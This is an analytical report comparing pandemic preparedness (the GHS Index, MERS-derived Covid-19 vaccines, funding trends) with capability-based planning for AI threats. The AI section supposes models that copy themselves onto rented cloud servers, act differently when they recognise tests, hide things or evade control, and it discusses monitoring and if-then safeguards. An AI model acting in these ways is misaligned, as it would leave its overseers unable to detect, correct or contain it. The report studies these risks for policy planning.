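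The result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with figures from the WHO and from The Economist, and the relationship disappeared. In countries that scored below 40, the IHME estimates were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. Many of those countries have no reliable death records, so all three groups had to fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and The Economist rely too heavily on officially reported Covid-19 deaths, which miss many deaths. This is plausible, since a study in Zambia found that the true number was about ten times the reported one. Even so, much of the evidence for the index comes from countries without reliable death records.

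Three of the researchers also had a stake in the answer because they worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, although the paper declares no competing interests. They did publish the unfavourable results with the favourable one. The GHS Index website, however, announced that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had achieved lower death rates than less prepared ones. A correlation of minus 0.39 is too weak to support that claim, because it accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries.

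### Islands and border controls

Researchers in New Zealand who did not develop the index have since found a similar relationship, but only in some countries. In their 2025 study, summarised in *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson separated 47 island jurisdictions from 142 others. They used the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced, and adjusted for income and corruption.

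| | Islands | Non-islands |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess deaths per 100,000 people | 59 | 193 |
| Effect of a score 10 points higher | No clear relationship | About 27 fewer deaths, starting from 100 |

This supports the finding by Ledesma and colleagues but is not fully independent of it. The estimates of excess deaths came from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates.

Boyd and colleagues think islands did better mainly because they could control their borders. A country that kept the virus out had less need for laboratories and hospital beds, so its scores on those mattered less. They also report that countries that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus tended to have low excess mortality. They want future versions of the index to give border controls more weight.

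The study counted Britain as an island, so the favourable result for non-islands doesn't apply to it. Britain had the geography to restrict entry but had done little to prepare for it. The 2011 strategy had assumed that any plan to do so would fail, and Hallett found that in January 2020 the government had no framework for comparing the costs and benefits of different border measures.

### Wealth, trust and good government

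A country's score may also reflect other advantages. Rich countries can afford more laboratories and hospitals, and they got vaccines first. Both teams adjusted for income, but income per person can't measure everything that wealth buys. In 2024 Joseph Dieleman and other researchers argued in a critique that tests of preparedness measures must account for income properly.

Dieleman had helped with an earlier, less favourable study, *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), which compared 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, after standardising both. "We tortured the data looking for a relationship," Dieleman says in Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong*. The study did find lower infection rates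 where people trusted the government and one another, and where there was less corruption.

The favourable studies also suggest that government matters more than plans. Of the index's six categories, political and social risks was the most strongly linked to fewer deaths in both studies. This category includes inequality, public confidence in the government and how well the government works. Ledesma and colleagues found that a score 5 points higher in this category went with a death ratio 0.30 lower, and only this category still predicted fewer deaths when they used the other two sets of estimates. The same increase in emergency planning went with a ratio 0.07 lower, and running exercises had no clear effect. The United States had the highest overall score, but among 57 rich countries it ranked 30th in the political and social category and, in Ledesma and colleagues' analysis, had the 41st-lowest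 death ratio.

If effective governments both prepare better and respond better, some of the benefit that the studies attribute to preparation will be due to good government. A country that buys laboratories without improving its government might gain much less than the averages suggest. *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* argues that comparing countries at a single point in time is a poor way to measure the effect of preparation, and that existing scores don't measure the political leadership needed to carry out plans.

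Following countries over time is a better method. *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared how health systems in 191 countries changed during the pandemic. According to Boyd and colleagues, the study found that higher scores prevented falls in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. This is a benefit of preparedness, but it doesn't show that preparedness reduced deaths from Covid-19.

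Even if higher scores did save lives, the studies would not show how well preparation transfers from one threat to another. The index measures a country's general capacity, and a laboratory earns the same points whether a government built it for influenza or for SARS. A favourable result would show that general capacity helped against a new virus. To measure transfer, researchers would also need to know how much the same capacity would have helped against the disease each country expected. The 2009 influenza pandemic offers a rough check. European countries had plans for pandemic influenza, but differences in how complete those plans were did not explain why some countries fared worse than others.

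A more direct test would compare countries with similar wealth and government, some that had prepared mainly for influenza and others for a coronavirus. South Korea and Taiwan are the obvious candidates for the second group, but two countries are too few to separate the effect of their preparations from the effects of everything else they did.

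## Vaccine research that carried over to a new virus

Some of Britain's vaccine research was useful against Covid-19, although its plans for testing and quarantine were of little use. Scientists in Britain and the United States had spent years on vaccines for MERS, a much rarer coronavirus disease, and began adapting that work within days of learning the new virus's genetic sequence. The reuse of earlier work is easier to trace here than in national plans, because the scientists had published much of what they knew before the pandemic and the dates of the later steps are on record.

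### Platforms and prototype pathogens

*Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian, 2021) describes two ways to fund vaccine research without knowing which pathogen will come next. One is to develop a vaccine platform, a way of making and delivering vaccines that stays nearly the same whatever the target. An mRNA vaccine, for example, carries genetic instructions for one of a virus's proteins, which the recipient's cells then make. A viral-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to deliver the instructions. Developers can adapt either type to a new virus mainly by changing the instructions. Many older vaccines contain the whole pathogen, killed or weakened, and less of the work on one carries over to the next.

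Funders can also pay for research on a prototype pathogen, a member of a virus family that scientists study to prepare for its relatives. The prototype may never cause a pandemic, but scientists may learn things that apply to related viruses, such as which protein a vaccine should target and which animals are suitable for testing the vaccine.

Funders of vaccine platforms are betting that the method will work against whatever virus appears, and funders of prototype research that the next virus will belong to a family someone has studied. The two kinds of work are more useful together, because knowing the right target helps most when there is a quick way to make a vaccine against it.

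### Two changes to the spike protein

Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. Vaccines tend to work better if they expose the immune system to the shape the spike has before fusion. Researchers had learned this partly from RSV, a common cause of lung infections in babies. However, the coronavirus spike is unstable and easily changes into its later shape.

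In *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen*, Pallesen and colleagues (2017) described a way to hold the MERS spike in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. They replaced two of the spike's amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, with a stiffer one called proline. This greatly increased the amount of protein they could produce, and the protein prompted strong antibody responses. The same two changes worked on the spikes of SARS and of a coronavirus that causes colds.

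*SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team from the US National Institutes of Health, Moderna and several universities put the altered MERS spike into an mRNA vaccine and found that it protected mice from a lethal dose of MERS. The genetic sequence of the new virus became public on 10 January 2020. Within 24 hours, the team had made the same two changes to its spike on a computer, without first checking in the laboratory that they would work. Production for human trials started within five days, and the first trial began on 16 March, 66 days after the sequence came out.

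Pfizer and BioNTech, Novavax, and Johnson & Johnson used the same two changes. The Pfizer vaccine was 95 per cent effective in its final trial and the Moderna vaccine was 94.1 per cent effective in its own, according to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*, a 2026 review.

The changes probably improved the vaccines but may not have sped up their development. In mice, the altered MERS spike produced a stronger immune response than the natural one. But a team unaware of the changes could have started just as quickly with the natural spike, which the University of Oxford used. Much of the speed came from the vaccine platform. Corbett and colleagues say it typically takes more than a year to prepare the cells for a protein vaccine and make enough for a trial, but only weeks to make an mRNA vaccine.

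### Oxford's head start

The Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine used a viral vector called ChAdOx1, a chimpanzee virus that researchers had altered so it could not reproduce. *Witness Statement of Professor Dame Sarah Gilbert* (Gilbert, 2025) describes how the team she led had prepared. By April 2020, researchers had started or finished 12 early-stage human trials of vaccines built on this vector.

One of those vaccines was for MERS. In 2018, Folegatti, Bittaye and colleagues gave it to 24 healthy adults at one of three dose levels (*Safety and immunogenicity of a candidate Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus viral-vectored vaccine*, 2020). The researchers attributed no serious reactions to the vaccine. Antibody levels rose at every dose, though only four of the nine people on the highest dose had antibodies that could neutralise the live virus a month later. The trial was too small and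 too far from any outbreak to show whether the vaccine prevented MERS, but a single dose had protected monkeys.

Because of that trial, the team could give Covid-19 volunteers the highest MERS dose immediately, instead of starting low and working up. *Safety and immunogenicity of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine against SARS-CoV-2* (Folegatti, Ewer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trial enrolled 1,077 people in the four weeks from 23 April. Moderna's first trial had begun more than five weeks before Oxford's, but its second phase started only on 29 May, after Oxford had finished enrolling. This fits Gilbert's account that knowing the dose saved a step, although the two teams differed in many other ways.

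Gilbert gives two further reasons for the speed, neither of which depended on knowledge of MERS. The team overlapped steps that it would normally have done in sequence. For instance, it kept manufacturing during a three-week test for bacterial contamination, at the risk of having to throw the material away. It also found a faster way to make the first stock of vaccine. Before the pandemic, a project might wait one or two years for funding between a laboratory batch and the next stage. Some of the planning came from a proposal for a Disease X vaccine that Gilbert had sent to CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. CEPI did not fund the proposal, but the team used the plan in 2020.

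| | Known before January 2020 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Two changes stabilised the spikes of three other coronaviruses | Whether they would work on the new spike |
| mRNA vaccine | Protected mice against MERS | Whether it would protect people |
| Oxford vector | Tolerable dose, and immune responses to MERS in people | Whether it would protect people, and how much a second dose would add |

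Only three people in the MERS trials had provided results after a second dose when the pandemic interrupted the work.

### How much time the earlier work saved

The 2017 paper and the 2018 trial show that the knowledge existed beforehand, but it is much harder to say how many months that knowledge saved. The UK Health Security Agency told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the MERS research made the Oxford vaccine possible "in part". The most detailed accounts come from scientists who did the work and have an interest in showing that it was worth funding. The paper by Monrad and colleagues has three authors, one of whom worked for CEPI.

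CEPI's *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days* compares the 326 days it took to bring a Covid-19 vaccine into emergency use with the previous record of almost 1,800 days, for mumps. Earlier research doesn't account for the whole difference, because governments also spent enormous sums and paid for vaccines before knowing whether they worked.

High infection rates also shortened the trials. A final-stage trial has to continue until enough people have fallen ill to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Suppose it needs 150 cases among 15,000 unvaccinated participants. If 1 per cent of them fall ill each month, the trial takes one month, but at 0.1 per cent it takes ten months.

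Sinopharm, a Chinese state-owned company, made its vaccine from killed virus, an old method that needed neither mRNA nor the altered spike. China gave it conditional approval at the end of December 2020, the same month Britain authorised the Pfizer and Oxford vaccines. So money and high infection rates might have produced some vaccine within a year without any work on MERS, though Chinese researchers had their own experience of SARS. Sinopharm's vaccine was less effective in trials than the mRNA vaccines, which suggests that the earlier research may have improved the vaccines more than it sped up the first one.

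### Where the transfer stopped

Other developers had similar advantages and failed. The American company Inovio had a DNA vaccine for MERS that had produced neutralising antibodies in 34 of 68 people. It adapted the vaccine for Covid-19 but gave up in 2022. Merck had a licensed Ebola vaccine built on a viral vector. It tried the same vector against Covid-19 and stopped in January 2021 because the immune response was too weak. The German company CureVac used both mRNA and the altered spike, but its vaccine was only 48 per cent effective. A funder who had compared the human trials of MERS vaccines in 2019 would have had little reason to prefer Oxford's to Inovio's. Funding several platforms was sensible, even though some of the money would be wasted.

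A vaccine platform can carry over its faults as well as its strengths. The Oxford vaccine caused a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder, which the Inquiry examined in its report on vaccines, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Rapid development of Oxford COVID vaccine and set-up of RECOVERY trial* (2026). Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which used a related vector, caused the same disorder. It was far too rare to show up in a trial of 24 people, or even one of 1,077.

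Exact designs seem to transfer less widely than general ideas. The idea of holding a protein in its early shape came partly from research on RSV, which belongs to a different virus family, but the two proline changes worked because coronavirus spikes are built alike. HIV is harder because it causes lifelong infections in which one person may carry many strains, and Gilbert says it needs a different approach. Even within a virus family, earlier research doesn't guarantee a vaccine. Research on yellow fever and dengue sped up work on vaccines for Zika, a related virus, but by August 2024 no Zika vaccine had a licence.

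*A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* reported in February 2026 that MERS still had no vaccine. One obstacle is that MERS outbreaks may be too small for a normal trial of a vaccine's efficacy. Research on MERS vaccines has therefore done much more good against Covid-19 than against MERS.

Doctors also need treatments in case no vaccine works. Hallett, in *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* (2026), credits Britain's RECOVERY trial with identifying dexamethasone, a steroid already used for other conditions, as a treatment for Covid-19. The drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain by March 2021. The trial could test several drugs at once in hospitals across the country, which would have been useful against a virus from any family.

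### Why funders underpay for knowledge that transfers

Vaccines for rare epidemics are a poor business. Funders sometimes promise to buy a vaccine if a company develops one, but if they pay by the dose, a company whose vaccine stops an outbreak early sells fewer doses. Monrad and colleagues argue that funders who pay for one pathogen at a time create another problem, because they ignore what the research might contribute to vaccines for other pathogens.

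Suppose a MERS vaccine is worth £50 million against MERS alone. One company could make it from killed virus for £40 million, and another could make it on a reusable platform for £60 million. A funder who counts only MERS will choose the killed virus and reject the platform as a loss. But if the platform work also has a 10 per cent chance of saving £500 million in a later epidemic, it is worth £100 million. After costs, it gains £40 million, compared with £10 million for the cheaper vaccine. Each further use of the platform widens the gap between what the funder will pay and what the work is worth.

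MERS had caused 866 confirmed deaths worldwide by the end of January 2020, so a funder could reasonably have thought a vaccine for it was a low priority. Hallett cites a study estimating that Covid-19 vaccines saved about 475,000 lives in England and Scotland by March 2023. If the MERS research accounts for just 1 per cent of those, it saved about 4,750 lives, more than five times the number of confirmed MERS deaths.

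Monrad and colleagues want funders to pay more for work that is likely to transfer. They suggest, for example, a larger reward for the first company to show that a platform works in a final-stage trial, since every later user benefits. CEPI already required applicants for platform funding to plan laboratory or animal studies on three different pathogens. Monrad and colleagues also want funders to consider possible misuse, because some research on helping viral vectors evade the immune system could help someone make a more dangerous virus.

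However, almost any researcher can say their work might help against some future disease. Monrad and colleagues admit that they know the value of the MERS research only with hindsight, and that such benefits are hard to quantify in advance. They show that funders should pay more for transferable research than it is worth against one disease, but not how much more. CEPI's requirement is a useful safeguard because it makes applicants test before a pandemic whether a platform transfers.

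### Virus families and the 100-day goal

The WHO has moved toward what Monrad and colleagues recommended. In 2024 it expanded on its 2018 list of priority diseases by publishing a framework that assessed 28 whole families of viruses and a group of bacteria, and encouraged research on prototypes within them. Planners who work this way no longer have to guess the exact virus, although they may still be unprepared for one from a neglected family.

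CEPI counts about 260 viruses known to infect people, in roughly 25 families. To cover every family, it proposes a library of up to 100 prototype vaccines. Some would go through safety and dosing trials in people, and most would go unused in any one pandemic. CEPI's $3.5 billion plan was meant to start and coordinate work on the library over five years.

CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new virus. It calculates that a developer who matched the fastest time for each stage during Covid-19 would have needed a little under nine months. Human trials and registration would have taken about seven of those months, twice the 100-day target. Faster design alone therefore can't meet the target, however good the prototypes are. CEPI also wants to agree on trial methods and recruit volunteers before an outbreak, and to change how regulators judge emergency vaccines.

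The last of these may be the hardest, because a 100-day vaccine is meant to stop an outbreak while it is small, and a small outbreak provides too few cases to show quickly whether a vaccine works. Regulators would probably have to judge the vaccine by the immune responses it produces, so they would need to know beforehand which responses protect people. Prototype research could help to identify those responses, but by 2020 nobody had done so for MERS itself.

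In early 2025 Uganda came close to the kind of start CEPI wants. Researchers began a trial of a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after officials confirmed an outbreak. But they already had doses of a candidate vaccine, so this tested their preparation for trials, not their ability to design a vaccine for a new virus. The outbreak was also too small to show whether the vaccine worked.

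### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Grants for coronavirus vaccines have fallen steeply since the pandemic. Fleming, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development*, added up awards from governments and foundations. They separately counted money for broadly protective vaccines, which are meant to work against future variants or several coronaviruses. The approximate totals in the first column come from percentages they report.

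| Year | All coronavirus vaccine grants | Broadly protective vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $500 million | $199 million |
| 2023 | about $500 million | $99 million |
| 2024 | about $110 million | $35 million |
| 2025 | $35 million | $26 million |

The United States provided nearly all the funding for broadly protective vaccines in 2024 but none in 2025. All of the 2025 funding came from two grants.

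Research itself has probably fallen less steeply. Fleming and colleagues assign the full value of each grant to the year in which it starts, so a large award from 2022 may still be paying salaries in 2025. They also leave out companies' spending. CEPI, which paid for the study, has an interest in showing a shortage.

Some of the decline may also be reasonable. Existing vaccines still protect well against severe Covid-19, and if manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines within weeks, there is less need to develop a broad vaccine in advance. But this argument depends on continuing to develop mRNA vaccines. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and would favour other platforms. The figures from Fleming and colleagues exclude cancellations of existing awards, so in this respect they understate the cuts.

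Funding for mpox vaccines also rose and fell with an outbreak, falling from about $169 million in 2023 to $32 million in 2025. Gilbert, by contrast, applied for British funding for MERS research in 2016, nearly four years before Covid-19 appeared. A funder who waited for a coronavirus pandemic would have paid too late for the 2018 trial. In April 2026 Hallett warned Britain not to let its vaccine capability decline, and recommended that a panel of pharmaceutical experts oversee the country's readiness to develop, buy and manufacture vaccines and treatments.

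## Planning methods for AI threats that cannot be ranked

Vaccine funders can list the families of viruses known to infect people, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways AI could cause a disaster, and experts disagree widely about how likely the suggested ones are. AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

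Rules based on computing power show how an early measure can become outdated. Some governments use the amount of computing power used to train an AI model to decide whether it needs stricter risk management. Developers have since made models much better by letting them use more computing power to work out each answer, so a rule based only on training may miss some capable models. But waiting is risky too. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, argues that governments can't wait until such AI exists because they will need years to build the necessary institutions.

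Capability-based planning lets a government prepare for threats without deciding which is most likely. A government or company can also use if-then commitments to prepare without predicting when a threat will arrive.

### From military planning to emergencies

A country that builds its forces to fight one particular enemy may end up fighting another. In 2001 the US Defense Department announced that it would plan around how an adversary might fight instead of who it might be, and in 2002 Paul Davis of RAND published a method for this. No budget covers everything that planners' scenarios call for, so they also have to choose a set of capabilities they can afford.

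The US Department of Homeland Security used the same approach for domestic emergencies. It derived its 2007 list of target capabilities from its 12 terrorism scenarios and three others, for an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this mix of scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism and continued to shape it long after the threats had changed.

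Planners who use scenarios to decide which capabilities they need can still misidentify threats. Leaving out a scenario does less harm when another one calls for the same capability. For example, a team that can treat hundreds of injured people is useful after both a bombing and an earthquake, so planners could leave out either one. But if no scenario involves contaminated drinking water, they may never train anyone to deal with it.

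Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but its risk register treats AI as a chronic risk that builds up over time, not as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues found that the government had not assigned any official body to work out what the country would need in an AI crisis.

### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a small trial of capability-based planning for AI. It covered four classes of threat, and for each class they chose three two-way distinctions:

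| Class of threat | First distinction | Second distinction | Third distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Few or many have access to the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not improved itself |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised use | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biological threats | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised use | Few or many have access to the AI |
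| Cyber threats | Intended or unintended | Few or many have access to the AI | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three two-way distinctions give eight combinations, so the design requires eight scenarios in each class and 32 in total. However, the paper gives totals of 28 and 29 in different places. Mengesha and colleagues wanted the scenarios to differ as much as possible, regardless of how likely they were. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose a more severe one, so the collection leans towards extreme disasters.

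They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. Officials can work out many of these needs without a forecast. Suppose an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials could ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to shut the computers down. They would need the same answers whether the chance was 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

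To rate a capability against a scenario, the researchers answered three yes-or-no questions and used two three-point scales:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
- **Effectiveness:** from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis.
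- **Externalities:** from costs in money and effort alone to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

They rated effectiveness and externalities separately because a measure can be both very effective and very damaging, as shutting down a country's data centres might be.

They then compared five rules a government could use to set priorities. A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets these conditions:

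| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No regret | Helps at least partly, without severe externalities |
| Decisive only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe externalities |
| Do no harm | Helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps at least partly, and has no substitute |
| Worst case | Same as load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios |

### What the pilot found

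Two coordination capabilities, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, led the ranking under every rule except the one that counted only decisive measures. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use came top. It was decisive in 32 per cent of scenarios, compared with 4 per cent for mobilising institutions.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules still agree in a full study, a government could act before settling how much risk it will accept. But the rules agree partly because they overlap. Any scenario that counts under "do no harm" also counts under "no regret", and under four of the five rules a measure can count even if it helps only partly. The one rule that requires more than partial help gave a different order. Coordination may be a sensible place to start, but these results give little reason to think it would end a crisis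 on its own.

None of the rules accounts for price, either. The researchers rated any purely financial cost as low, however large, so a "no-regret" capability could still cost more than it is worth, especially if no crisis comes.

The pilot also suggests that governments could improvise very little. Twelve of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated would usually need advance preparation. They put the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. The gap was smaller for biological threats (38 per cent) and cyber threats (36 per cent), where existing institutions could handle part of the response.

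Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, all of them will work only 28 per cent of the time. A government with most of the capabilities it needs may therefore still be badly prepared. The most extreme scenarios, existential catastrophes, also required extra ways to contain AI models and the computers they run on, compared with global catastrophes that humanity would survive.

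All these figures are illustrative. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and had to guess how well governments would do things that no government has tried. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 judgements from each rater. The researchers also gave every scenario equal weight, so the results depend on which scenarios they included, just as counts of simulated futures depend on how an analyst divides up the possibilities.

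Mengesha and colleagues also compared their scenarios with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of the five, and they conclude that the capabilities are worth having under the government's own view of the future. That conclusion is too strong, because only 14 per cent of the scenarios fitted the world called "Slow Burn", and much of the preparation could be wasted if that world comes about.

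Their practical advice depends less on the ratings. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis now, and checking which AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators officials already work with. Both steps require few resources. The think tank Chatham House found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, rather than beforehand.

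### If-then commitments

MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the if-then commitment as an example of preparation that takes few resources. An AI developer might promise tighter security and constant monitoring if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The promise is equally useful whether tests show this in 2027 or 2040, which matters because forecasts of when AI will reach a given level have moved by many years. It also follows the advice Neustadt and Fineberg drew from the swine flu programme, which was to decide at the start what evidence would change the plan.

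These commitments have already affected what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold. They also describe a stronger commitment in OpenAI's framework, under which the company would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards met a higher standard.

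An if-then commitment works only if the developer has named the right capability and can detect it. Suppose a developer's list covers 60 per cent of the capabilities that could lead to a disaster, and its tests detect 80 per cent of those. The promised precautions will then start in 48 per cent of dangerous cases. Perfect tests would raise this only to 60 per cent, because the developer is not testing for the rest. Testing is also getting harder because models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

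Competition can weaken a promise even when the test works. Companies set different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the version of Anthropic's policy published in February 2026 makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take verifiable measures. This condition is understandable, since the company would otherwise lose business to less careful rivals, but it means the precaution no longer depends only on the danger.

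*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes experiments in which players together had to contribute enough money to prevent a climate disaster. When nobody knew exactly how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI companies may hold back in the same way if they don't know where the danger begins or what their rivals would do.

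Mengesha proposes a public registry of if-then plans. An independent panel would choose a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would extend if-then planning to many more organisations, but somebody would still have to think of the scenarios. Mengesha expects resistance, because each company would bear the cost of its own precautions while everyone shared the benefit.

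### Risks missing from company frameworks and laws

Developers publish their if-then commitments in documents called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, usually from among weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

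None of the 12 companies scored above 10 per cent for committing to look for unfamiliar kinds of risk before releasing a model. Meta and Cohere scored highest for having a process to find new risks after release, with 50 per cent each, and nine companies scored 10 per cent or less. Meta also had the best plan for adding new risks to its assessments, but the plan takes effect only if a model could enable someone to carry out an entire threat scenario, which may be too late.

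The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their practices. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended testing of its models in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for what was in its framework. They also assessed the version of the framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. A company with a low score may therefore still be looking for unfamiliar risks, but outsiders can't rely on its framework for assurance that it is.

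Part of the problem is that OpenAI includes a risk in its framework only if the risk is measurable, among other criteria. That makes sense for a commitment that depends on tests, but nobody can test for a danger they haven't thought of. Most of the lists also omit some existing harms. Mengesha gives the example of psychological harm to vulnerable people who use AI models for long periods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls for fast, broad screening before release, so that developers don't release models with risks they know nothing about.

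The law only partly fills the gap. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which names the same four kinds of risk and requires signatories to look for others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by a minimum amount of harm and a short list of causes, including help with weapons, serious crimes by an AI without meaningful human oversight, and an AI that evades control. A harm that builds slowly could fall outside that definition. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the fine has little effect on unfamiliar risks if the framework promises little about them.

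Governments can also learn of new dangers from the incident reports that California already requires and that New York will require from January 2027. These reports help only after something has gone wrong, and only if officials can act on them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the rules contain little about what a government should be able to do once it receives one.

### The case for general resilience

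People who doubt that anyone can list AI's dangers in advance often favour general preparation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually and that people will keep control of important decisions. They reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to work from. They recommend resilience instead, by which they mean acting now to deal better with unexpected developments later.

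Many of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor propose should be useful however AI develops, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. But they accept that some forms of resilience could backfire. If companies release powerful models openly, more people can build defences and no single firm holds all the power, but an AI system that has escaped human control might be harder to stop. Restricting access would reduce that danger but concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences. They recommend cautiously promoting openness for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently.

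Changing course may be harder than this suggests. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a developer can release a restricted model later but can't undo an open release. But restrictions may not hold for long. Casper and Mindermann report estimates that openly available models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, without assuming that AI is a normal technology. Controls on which models exist and who can use them become less practical as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Society therefore also needs ways to reduce the harm from AI that is already widely available. Against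 AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and limit how many people can open sensitive files. Bernardi and colleagues see such measures as a complement to controls on AI itself.

There is little evidence that resilience works against AI threats. Bengio and colleagues found that most measures were largely untested against them, although plans for responding to cyberattacks were relatively mature. Some defences can also help attackers, since criminals can use the same tools as companies to find faults in software.

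In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience and describe the drawbacks of drastic measures such as restricting which models companies may release. According to Stephen Downes, a commentator who disagrees with the essay, its main objections are that such measures restrict people because of harms that have not yet happened, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

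### Whether loss of control is different

The main argument against relying on general resilience is that it would not bring an AI system back under human control. Spare hospital beds are useful after many kinds of disaster, but they can't make an AI system obey instructions or reveal that it is hiding something.

Casper and Mindermann, drawing on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treat societal resilience as a complement to prevention. They consider resilience research essential for dealing with misuse of openly available models because that misuse is so difficult to prevent. For loss of control, they set out a separate technical programme that includes tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI, and methods for keeping a model's written reasoning accurate enough for people to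 monitor. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' precautions against loss of control were still vastly underdeveloped and often only described research the companies hoped to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gave it power over important ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release, partly with the help of other AI systems.

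This works well for a robot that makes obvious mistakes. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well until it has more power, because its good record on minor tasks would be misleading. Models that can recognise tests make the problem more pressing, although recognising a test is not the same as planning to deceive. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy.

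The best argument for resilience is that technical solutions can also rest on a wrong guess. A method for reading a model's reasoning may be useless if later models reason in a form that people can't follow, and a safeguard in one company's model doesn't protect against a rival's. External limits on an AI system, such as bank controls that require a person to approve large payments, don't depend on the system being honest, though they may still fail if it can deceive or bypass that person.

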